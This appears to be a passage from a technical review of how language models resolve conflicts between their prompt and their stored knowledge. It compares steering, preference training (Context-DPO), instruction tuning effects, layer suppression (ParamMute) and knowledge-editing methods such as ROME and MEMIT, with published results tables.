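The classifier results also limit how far a direction from factual questions can generalize. A classifier trained on factual questions was near chance at identifying the source of code replies in most layers, but it reached 80.65% accuracy in the best layer of the largest model. Larger models may therefore represent factual and code conflicts more similarly. Lou and colleagues did not test code.

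### Conflicts between passages

If two passages in a prompt disagree, an instruction to follow the prompt doesn't settle which one the model should use. For *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 5,781 examples of such conflicts. In some, one passage is false or outdated, while in others the passages express different viewpoints and a good reply should cover them all.

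The researchers estimated each passage's influence by its Shapley value, the average amount that adding the passage to some of the others raises the likelihood of the model's reply. Llama-3.1-8B relied heavily on whichever passage came first. When the passages described different people or things with the same name, the first one accounted for 69.0% of the total influence, with an average of about three passages per prompt. When the passages gave opposing viewpoints, its share was 35.0%, with an average of 4.5 passages. Shuffling the passages did not remove this preference.

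To correct this, Yang and colleagues ran the model on each passage alone and averaged the activations. From this average they subtracted the activation for all the passages together, and they added the resulting direction while the model wrote its reply. They compared this balancing method with steering that makes a model rely more on its context as a whole. The table shows accuracy on the three tasks with a single correct answer.

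| Model | Steering | Conflicting reasoning | False claims | Claims from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | More context | 34.2% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced passages | 37.0% | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 35.7% | 51.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More context | 42.1% | 52.6% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Balanced passages | 45.7% | 56.0% | 64.1% |

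Balancing did better in five of the six comparisons. But steering Llama toward the context in general gave more than half of balancing's gain on every task, so a control for source reliance can help even here, although it can't favour one passage over another. Balancing gives a true and a false passage equal weight, so it doesn't identify the true one. Llama still got nearly two-thirds of the false-claim questions wrong with balancing.

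On all three tasks, balancing also slightly reduced the share of Llama's statements that the passages supported. It made GPT-OSS-20B's summaries a little less balanced when the passages gave compatible answers at different levels of detail.

### Inside a single head

Heads may also be too coarse a unit. In many models, a head produces 128 numbers at each token position, and each number multiplies one column of the head's block of the output matrix:

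head's contribution = x₁ × column 1 + x₂ × column 2 + … + x₁₂₈ × column 128

The columns point in different directions, so they can promote different words. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested every fourth number in one late head of LLaMA2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model scored 70.5%. Steering the whole head raised accuracy to 73.7%, and steering only number 84 raised it to 74.5%. Steering some of the other numbers lowered accuracy. Steering four helpful numbers together raised it further than number 84 alone, but adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

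Number 84 was the best of the 32 that the researchers tried, so its small lead over the whole head could be partly luck. It also promoted the word "yes" in one of their examples. Promoting "yes" would raise accuracy if the model had been answering "no" too often, without helping it recall anything. Still, the finding suggests that PH3 may have damaged ordinary recall in Gemma partly because some of the numbers it removed were helpful. Feng and colleagues did not test knowledge conflicts, so nobody has shown that pruning parts of a head would avoid the damage.

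The full method, AUSteer, compares pairs of good and bad answers and selects up to 100 numbers that are consistently higher or consistently lower for the good answer. On five tests of common sense and arithmetic, the version that acts on heads raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 78.6% to 83.2%, while the best method that steers whole units reached 80.8%. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this version beat that method by only 0.15 points.

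AUSteer multiplies each chosen number by a fixed factor. Doing this at every token is equivalent to a very small parameter update, like the rescalings in (IA)³.

### Steering compared with prompting

Outside knowledge conflicts, researchers have compared steering with prompting on behaviours such as bringing a concept into a reply or adopting a persona. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, write that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders on AxBench, their steering benchmark.

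Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that part of the problem is applying a steering vector with the same strength at every token. They ran the same reply through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, and took the difference in activations as the instruction's steering effect. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an instruction to flatter the user changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. A constant vector can therefore be too weak where the instruction has a large effect and disruptive where it has almost none.

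Their replacement lets the activation h at each token set the strength:

steered activation = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly to steer at that token. Training adjusts z, w and b either to match the prompted model's activations or to make the steered model more likely to produce the prompted model's reply. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the best versions outperform earlier steering methods and compare favourably with prompting on AxBench and on adopting personas. But the training data come from the prompted model's replies, so a developer first needs a prompt that works.

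## Training a model to follow or resist its context

Training has so far given the most reliable control over whether a model uses its prompt or its stored knowledge. Minder and colleagues, for example, measured 95% pair accuracy in a fine-tuned model. A model learns to use whichever source gives the right answers in its training examples, so training doesn't always make it rely more on the prompt. Ordinary instruction tuning can increase that reliance at first and then undo some of the increase.

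### What the examples have to reward

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to name the capital of France after reading a passage:

| Passage | Rewarded answer | Where the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Passage or memory |
| The capital of France is Rome. | Rome | Passage only |
| Plant cells have rigid walls. | Paris | Memory only |

Training on true passages teaches the model little about which source to use, because the passage and the model's parameters lead to the same answer. Training on false passages rewards the model for answering from the passage. But a model trained only on false passages could learn to copy a name from whatever text comes before the question, so the developer also needs to include irrelevant passages and reward the model for ignoring them.

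Researchers used training to control whether a model relies on its context or its memory before they began pruning heads for that purpose. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), introduced in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li et al., 2023), added false and irrelevant passages to ordinary training data. *DisentQA* (Neeman et al., 2023) used false passages to train a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory.

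### Context-DPO

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) focused on false passages. They trained models to prefer a reply based on the passage over one based on memory, so the training data needed both replies for every question.

To build the ConFiQA benchmark, the researchers collected 30,295 facts about well-known people, places and things from Wikidata, an open database. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of about 100 words containing the true facts, and the researchers replaced the true answer and its aliases with a false answer of the same type. ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions. The first set has one false fact per question. The other two require the model to connect two to four facts, of which one is false in the second set and all are false in the third.

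For example, one question is who is head of state in the footballer Bobby Moore's country of citizenship. In the passages, Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the US president. The preferred reply reasons from these false claims to Komšić, while the rejected reply reasons from the facts to Charles III.

The replacements were sometimes flawed. In a passage altered to say that the Indian film *Gully Boy* is American, one sentence begins "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the software treated "in" as an abbreviation for India. The passage also still mentions Mumbai, a clue that the film is not American.

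The method trains on these pairs with the standard DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [change for preferred reply − change for rejected reply])

Here "change" is a reply's log probability in the model being trained minus its log probability in the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference.

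Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model gives the preferred reply a log probability of −12 and the rejected reply −8. Training starts from a copy of that model, so neither log probability has changed yet and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training moves the two log probabilities to −9 and −13, the changes are 3 and −5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.8), or 0.37.

The loss would fall just as far if the preferred reply stayed at −12 and the rejected reply dropped to −16. DPO can therefore make the stored answer less likely without making the passage's answer more likely, much as pruning sometimes did. Something like this may have happened to Llama2-7B on the questions with one false fact in a chain, where its stored answers fell from 26.8% to 11.3% but its passage answers rose only from 45.4% to 54.3%.

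The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer. The ConFiQA figures are averages over its three sets, and the Natural Questions figures come from real search questions with altered passages. The reworded prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and asks what the answer is in Bob's opinion.

| Model | ConFiQA, no control | ConFiQA, reworded prompt | ConFiQA, ordinary fine-tuning | ConFiQA, Context-DPO | Natural Questions, no control | Natural Questions, reworded prompt | Natural Questions, Context-DPO |
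|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 48.6% | 60.0% | 49.7% | 66.4% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 29.4% | 23.2% | 31.0% | 57.7% | 60.7% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.0% | 40.0% | 25.1% | 58.0% | 54.5% | 85.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.6% | 44.1% | 19.4% | 63.5% | 54.8% | 87.0% | 92.5% |

Natural Questions is the better test of unseen conflicts, because the training data came from ConFiQA. Context-DPO raised the average on Natural Questions from 55% to 94%, but the reworded prompt alone reached 84%. The scoring is also loose, because a reply that mentions the passage's answer counts even if it also mentions the true one. Before training, Llama3-8B mentioned the passage's answer in 60.7% of replies and the true answer in 69.5%, so at least 30% of replies contained both. After training, the true answer appeared in only 8.5%, which is stronger evidence that the model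 had switched from its own knowledge to the passage.

The improvement also carried over to prompts containing a single false statement. In one test, the prompt states that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada and asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. With five solved examples in the prompt, the four models answered correctly 58% to 75% of the time before training and 80% to 83% after.

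There is less evidence on locality. Bi and colleagues tested general abilities only with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. No model lost more than 2.2 points on any of its three multiple-choice scores. This suggests that training did not teach the models the false facts, but it doesn't show that they kept their ability at mathematics or programming. The researchers also didn't test the models on irrelevant passages, which are an obvious risk for a model trained to follow every passage it is given.

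Training on supplied text has had larger side effects in other work. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on tasks whose answers depend on a given text. Its replies became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter replies were not the whole cause, because the scores still fell considerably when replies of similar length from before and after training were compared.

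### Whether preference training is necessary

Bi and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning, which trains only on the preferred replies, is not enough to make a model follow its context. Their results support this, since such fine-tuning raised no model's average score on ConFiQA by 2 points or more.

Another experiment gave the opposite result. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the instruct version of Llama3-8B on 32,580 reading-comprehension questions. On the ConFiQA questions with a single false fact, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 26.2% to 78.0%. Across all three ConFiQA sets, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 67.1%, slightly above the 66.3% for Context-DPO trained on a similar amount of data.

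Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore work well, even on kinds of conflict that its training data did not contain. KAFT, which trained on both true and false passages, did slightly better, at 71.0%. The two papers used different training examples and scoring rules, so it is unclear which difference produced the disagreement.

But fine-tuning did not always generalise. On FaithEval, whose passages argue for a false answer throughout, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama3-8B's score from 63.6% to 63.2%, and KAFT raised it only to 65.2%. A Qwen model gained about 4 points from either method. Gains from training can vary as much across conflict tests as gains from steering.

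### How instruction tuning can weaken reliance on the prompt

Instruction tuning trains a model on a broad mix of requests and good replies. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that it first makes a model better at using the text it gets, then partly reverses that improvement. The early improvement is to be expected, since many requests come with documents or data.

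They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, for up to two passes through the data. As training progressed, they tested the models on three kinds of conflict:

- altered biographies of 500 real people;
- 400 questions about passages describing fictional world events, with the answers at varied positions in the passage;
- instructions to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word.

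On the fictional events, Llama2-7B's use of the passage's answer rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training on TULU and then declined. On the quotations, it rose from 40% to 70% and began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. Meanwhile, average scores on standard tests of mathematics, reasoning, recall and reading kept improving, so those tests alone would not reveal the decline. Explicitly telling the model to prioritise the context did not prevent it.

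The decline remained when Goyal and colleagues removed the overlap between the instruction data and the test passages, so the models' memorising facts that contradicted the passages can't be the whole explanation. It also remained when they trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that come with a context, so a shortage of such examples can't fully explain it either.

They attribute the decline to examples that include a context the model doesn't need. Suppose one example has a passage about Emmy's love of playing the violin, and another has a passage about Einstein's. The model needs the passage to answer a question about Emmy's instrument, because it has no stored information about her, but it can answer the same question about Einstein without the passage.

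In an invented example, the model first gives "violin" a probability of 10% for Emmy and 50% for Einstein. The loss is −log of the probability, so it is 2.30 for Emmy and 0.69 for Einstein. Emmy's example therefore has more influence on the weights, and the model learns to use the passage. Later, the probabilities are 97% and 80%, and the losses are 0.03 and 0.22. Most of the remaining loss now comes from Einstein, and training can reduce it by strengthening the model's stored link between Einstein and the violin. Over many examples, such updates make the model rely more on its memory again.

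Goyal and colleagues derived this sequence mathematically for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In Llama2-7B, attention to the passage also rose and then fell, though they don't claim that this caused the change in answers. Changing the data and adding regularisation, which limits how training alters the model, reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding false passages helped mainly on conflicts that resembled the added data, which is a concern for KAFT and Context-DPO as well. Context-DPO's conflict tests were all question-answering tasks, so they don't show whether it avoids this limit.

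Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuned models lose some of their ability to use supplied text when the prompt is in the chat template, the format that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user. They also found that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on the user's text, and suggest that models learn from this to give the user's words less weight. To counter this, they added a marker to the training examples that did depend on the text. Putting the same marker in a new prompt then made the model use the text more. A developer can therefore increase the model's use of the text for individual requests without searching for heads or directions inside the model.

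*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adopts the explanation from Goyal and colleagues and adds ConFiQA's false passages to its training data as a countermeasure.

Training with documents can also make a model rely too much on its prompt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with zero to eight relevant documents per question. Training with more documents improved accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but reduced it when there were no test documents or when they supported a wrong answer. The paper treats the lower accuracy with misleading documents as a weakness, whereas Context-DPO treats following a false passage as success. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, also found that models trained with context used it more and stored less in their weights.

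These findings don't necessarily contradict the decline Goyal and colleagues observed. If the documents contain facts the model lacks, the examples are like the one about Emmy, and training on them should teach the model to use the documents. The direction of the effect also varies among released models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training moved Qwen3 models an average of 12.7 points away from memory and Ministral-3 Instruct models 20.9 points toward it.

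### The same heads with different strengths

Instruction tuning might change how much a model relies on its context rather than its stored knowledge, either by involving new attention heads in the conflict between the two or by changing the influence of the heads already involved. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. It used false sentences and passages from ParaConflict, the dataset used in the JuICE experiments, and kept only questions whose two answers were each a single token. That left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about which sport an athlete plays.

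The instruct models followed false sentences much less often than the base models did, but nearly all the models followed false passages most of the time:

| Model | False sentence, base | False sentence, instruct | False passage, base | False passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

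Pandere and colleagues interpret this as scepticism toward short, unsupported claims. Such scepticism would protect a model from a false sentence that an attacker inserts into its prompt, but not from a well-written false article. It could also make the model ignore a short, true correction.

Part of the difference may come from how the prompts end. Each false sentence was followed immediately by an incomplete copy of itself, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", while each false passage was followed by a question and the start of an answer. Fouilhé and colleagues shifted one model's result by 95 points by changing only the form of the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a persuasive passage.

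The prompts also had no chat template, so that each pair of models received identical text. This makes the comparison of weights fairer, but people normally use instruct models with the template, and Wang and colleagues found that the template affects how a model uses supplied text.

Pandere and colleagues identified the important heads by measuring how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the stored answer and the prompt's answer. Each base model shared eight or nine of its top ten heads with its instruct version when tested with false sentences, and eight to ten when tested with false passages. Two random sets of ten would rarely share more than one. Only two or three heads in each family switched from promoting one answer to promoting the other. The important heads also stayed in the later layers.

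The connections between components changed more. After tuning, 38 of the base model's 50 most important connections remained in the top 50 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues therefore describe tuning as gating (changing the strength of existing heads) rather than rewiring, though they call the evidence on connections ambiguous for Qwen and Gemma. Gupta and Gupta's finding that a conflict direction barely turned during DPO is also consistent with gating.

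They also tested whether the heads affect the answer. In each model, they replaced the outputs of the top five context heads with average values, then did the same with the top five memory heads. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model followed a false sentence.

| Model | Context heads removed, base | Context heads removed, instruct | Memory heads removed, base | Memory heads removed, instruct |
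|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −31 | −10 | +8 | +4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −41 | −12 | +20 | +15 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −83 | −34 | +10 | +25 |

Removing five random heads from the later layers changed the rate by an average of 3 points or less. Removing context heads reduced the rate by a similar proportion in the base and instruct models, for example by 95% and 92% in Gemma, and by 46% and 38% in Llama. The drop in points was much smaller in the instruct models because they seldom followed the false sentence to begin with.

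A developer who wants an instruct model to follow its documents would remove memory heads instead, but removing five of them produced modest gains. Llama would still follow only about 30% of the false sentences, and no instruct model returned to the rate of its untuned base version.

Pandere and colleagues write that pruning methods developed on base models, such as PH3, "should transfer" to instruct versions. They inferred this from the overlap between the heads and did not report a direct test, such as pruning heads chosen in a base model from its instruct version. The overlap makes some transfer likely, but PH3 usually prunes 5% of a model's heads, and the best number to prune could change once tuning has altered their strength. Minder and colleagues found direct evidence of transfer for steering, where a direction found in a fine-tuned model also worked in the base and ordinary instruct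 versions.

If tuning mostly changes the strength of existing heads, a developer might get some of its effect by training only those heads.

### Training only selected heads

*LoFiT* (2024) (localized fine-tuning) combines a search for heads with a small amount of training. It works in two stages:

1. Freeze the model and attach adjustable multipliers to the output of every head. Train the multipliers on the task, and select the heads whose multipliers indicate the greatest need for a change.
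2. For each selected head, train a vector of offsets. When the model runs, add this vector to the head's output.

Like Zheng and Shi's search, LoFiT trains the multipliers together rather than scoring heads one at a time as PH3 does. Its offsets can also add something that no head was contributing, which pruning cannot do.

LoFiT trains few values. If a developer selects 32 heads with 128 numbers each, the offsets total 4,096 numbers, the same as one steering vector for a layer of width 4,096. But each offset is the same for every prompt, so, like any constant steering vector, it can't by itself detect whether a passage is relevant. LoFiT also needs labelled examples to choose the heads and train the offsets, so the developer still has to build a training set.

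### Suppressing feed-forward layers and then training

ParamMute acts on the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store facts, rather than on attention heads. Huang and colleagues measured what share of each layer's units was active while a Llama3-8B model wrote replies. In some layers about 60% to 85% of the way through the network, more units were active when the reply conflicted with the supplied passage. They chose the eight layers with the largest difference and multiplied the units' activations by λ. A value of 1 would leave a layer unchanged, but they used 0, which removes its contribution to the residual stream.

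They then trained a LoRA adapter on the suppressed model. The loss gives equal weight to two terms:

term 1 = −log P(answer with passage)

term 2 = max[0, γ − log P(answer with passage) + log P(answer without passage)]

Term 1 rewards the right answer. Term 2 penalizes the model unless the passage raises the answer's log probability by at least γ, which grows from 1 to 5 during training. If the log probability is −1 with the passage and −3 without it, the difference is 2, so term 2 is 0 early in training, when γ is 1, and 3 at the end, when γ is 5. Training can reduce term 2 by raising the answer's probability with the passage or by lowering it without the passage.

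The second of these did happen. The finished model assigned extremely low probabilities to the right answers when it had no passage. The adapter therefore suits a system that always supplies a document, but is a poor choice for one that sometimes doesn't.

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on CoFaithfulQA, which draws its questions from six existing datasets. The passages are accurate and the model's memory is wrong, as when a developer uses retrieval to correct outdated knowledge. Unlike most of the other comparisons, this one includes an internal intervention that requires no training. The table shows averages across the six datasets. DDR is a preference method that rewards accurate replies.

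| Control | Trains the weights | Passage's answer | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Reworded prompt | No | 55.6% | 7.9% |
| Suppression alone | No | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | 67.8% | 6.8% |
| KAFT | Yes | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Context-DPO | Yes | 65.6% | 7.0% |
| DDR | Yes | 69.5% | 6.9% |
| ParamMute's training alone | Yes | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression and training | Yes | 69.5% | 6.2% |

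Suppression alone did about as well as the trained models. It produced slightly more answers from the passage than ordinary fine-tuning did, and fewer answers from the model's stored knowledge than any method without suppression. This is some of the best evidence so far that an internal intervention can match a parameter update at controlling which source a model uses. One reason for caution is that Huang and colleagues chose the layers by measuring activations on CoFaithfulQA itself. They found the same activation pattern in other datasets and in larger models, but choosing the layers on separate questions would make the comparison fairer.

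Suppression alone gave only 1 point fewer passage answers than suppression with training, and training alone did almost as well as the two together. The combined method, ParamMute, was not consistently better than KAFT, which fine-tunes on false passages. KAFT gave slightly more passage answers on all three ConFiQA sets, while ParamMute gave fewer stored answers. ParamMute had a clearer lead when the prompt contained two extra retrieved passages, averaging 71.1% passage answers against KAFT's 69.1%.

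Some of ParamMute's remaining errors may have causes other than a failure to use the passage. Of 50 wrong answers that Huang and colleagues read, 24 partly matched the right answer, another 10 came from faulty labels, and 11 came from the model's memory. For 8 of those 11 questions, the model gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, which suggests that it had high confidence in the stored answers it still used.

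Suppression seriously harmed the model's performance on maths. Without a passage, the ParamMute model solved only 9.9% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 64.1% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues treat such losses as a sign that suppression successfully limits stored knowledge. But GSM8K mainly tests arithmetic and reasoning, so the eight layers must do more than recall facts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions where stored knowledge should matter more, accuracy fell only from 29.2% to 27.9%, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the small drop is not very reassuring.

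The suppression, not the adapter, caused the damage to mathematics. The same trained model solved 63.7% of the GSM8K problems with λ set back to 1 and 54.4% with λ at 0.5. A developer could therefore suppress the layers only when a request comes with a trusted document. But if that request also involves a calculation, the model would need the layers that the developer had suppressed.

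## Editing a stored fact or supplying it in the prompt

When a fact stored in a model goes out of date, a developer can use knowledge editing to change the weights so that the model recalls the new fact without help. The developer can also leave the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt. If the model still gives the old answer, the developer can then increase its reliance on the prompt. Head pruning could help only with this second method.

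### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They began by looking for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally and save every activation. The model answers Seattle.
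2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer wrongly.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved activation restored, and measure how much of Seattle's probability comes back.

The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up a subject's properties, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

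ROME treats the second weight matrix of one such layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the vector that enters W when the model reads the subject's name, and the value, Wk, is what the layer then adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Put the name after 50 short snippets of text and average the resulting keys. This gives k*.
2. Search by gradient descent for a layer output, v*, that makes the model answer Paris. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
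3. Change W so that k* produces v*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

C summarises the keys that the layer computes on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change away from directions that many other keys share.

In an invented example, keys and values have two numbers each. The first number in a value supports Seattle and the second supports Paris. W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and k* is (1, 1), so the current value is (3, 0). The target v* is (0, 3). C has 5 and 1.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so most other keys lie along the first direction. C⁻¹k* is then (0.2, 0.8), the denominator is 1, and Λ is (−3, 3). The last column shows the same edit without C.

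| Subject and key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value after an edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Seattle landmark with a common key, (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Seattle landmark with a rare key, (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1.4, 2.4) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

Both edits make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME keeps the landmark with the common key in Seattle, but neither edit preserves the location of the landmark with the rare key. An edit's locality depends on how much the subject's key overlaps with the keys of other subjects.

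The weight change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so a rank-1 LoRA adapter on W could hold the same edit, and a developer could turn the adapter on only for some requests. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-1 structure to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

ROME edits one fact at a time, while MEMIT, by the same group, computes changes for many facts together. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note that for a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers. AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025) constrains the change to a null space. If W is the layer's original weight matrix, K holds the keys to protect, and the weight change Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's outputs for those keys do not change. ROME only keeps the total error on other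 keys small.

### Success, paraphrases and specificity

Researchers usually score an edit on the original prompt (success), on rewordings of that prompt (paraphrase generalisation), and on questions about other subjects, whose answers should not change (specificity, a narrow form of locality).

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, to test all three. It measures specificity on neighbouring subjects that share the old answer, such as other buildings in Seattle, because an edit is most likely to affect those by mistake. The table shows their GPT-2 XL results on 7,500 of these facts. MEND trains a separate network to turn a gradient into a weight edit.

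| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three. Meng and colleagues edited the model to make Pierre Curie's field medicine. After the ROME edit, the model's output described Curie as a physician in response to differently worded prompts and still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After the MEND edit, the output described Millikan as a medical scientist too. But the output after the ROME edit also included the claim that Curie had invented the first vaccine, which shows that an edited model can produce unfounded details that fit the new fact.

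These scores are lenient because an edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

ROME's design is based on the idea that a developer should edit the layer that stores the fact. Meng and colleagues supported this by showing that the layers with large tracing effects were also, on average, the layers where edits generalised best. Hase and colleagues tested the idea on individual facts by tracing each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing each one at nine different layers.

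At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

This may be partly because the edits were easy. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure of edits at that layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

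They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing the stored answer or making it more probable. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained. It was most informative when the model had to recover the true answer from a noisy subject name, a task that copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

They suggest this is because an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, the old fact may remain in the model after a successful edit, which matters to anyone who needs to remove it.

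This result is a reason for caution when using activation measurements to choose which weights to change. PH3 is less exposed to this problem because it measures a head's effect by replacing its activation and then intervenes on that same activation. However, the JuICE experiments showed that scores for single heads are not a good guide when a developer removes several heads together.

### Letting the edited model write its own answer

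In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing could correct models' mistakes on ordinary questions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and edited each model to correct the answers it had got wrong. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

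Most of the drop came from the scoring, as the questions were only slightly harder than the usual ones. The usual editing test gives the model only the question from the edit, and it supplies the correct preceding words before the model produces each next word. A model that gets "Wilhelm" wrong in "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" is still given "Wilhelm" before it has to produce "Conrad". The test also cuts the reply off at the length of the right answer and gives credit for partial matches.

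Yang and colleagues varied these conditions on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, and WISE stores edits in added parameters.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
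| Model writes every word itself | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Reply ends where the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

For all four methods, the largest drop came from letting the model generate until it stopped on its own. Some edited models gave the right name but then kept repeating it or added something false, which made the reply unusable despite the correct name. Better training on when to stop might recover some of this loss, so the final row may understate how often the edit stored the new fact in the weights.

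### What happens after many edits

A developer who keeps a model up to date has to edit it repeatedly. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to each of three models, one after another, and then asked the questions again. ROME and MEMIT got at most 0.2% of them right. FT-M got 22.9% to 53.1%, but scored only 0.4% to 20.4% on unrelated questions, so its successes came with severe damage. GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate module, left unrelated answers intact but got no more than 2.2% of the edited questions right. (The paper gives 9.3% as the average success without FT-M. That figure includes FT-M, and without it the average is about 3%.)

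MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch than in smaller batches, though no method reached 30% at any batch size. When MEMIT edited 100 facts in five batches of 20, success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added, and each new batch was less successful than the one before.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent evaluation. It tests nine methods that train or change parameters, as well as SCR, a retrieval method that keeps new facts as text and adds relevant ones to the prompt. The models write freely, and a larger model judges their replies. The table shows results for ZsRE questions on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, which reasons in writing before it answers. All scores except those in the first column were measured after a sequence of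 edits.

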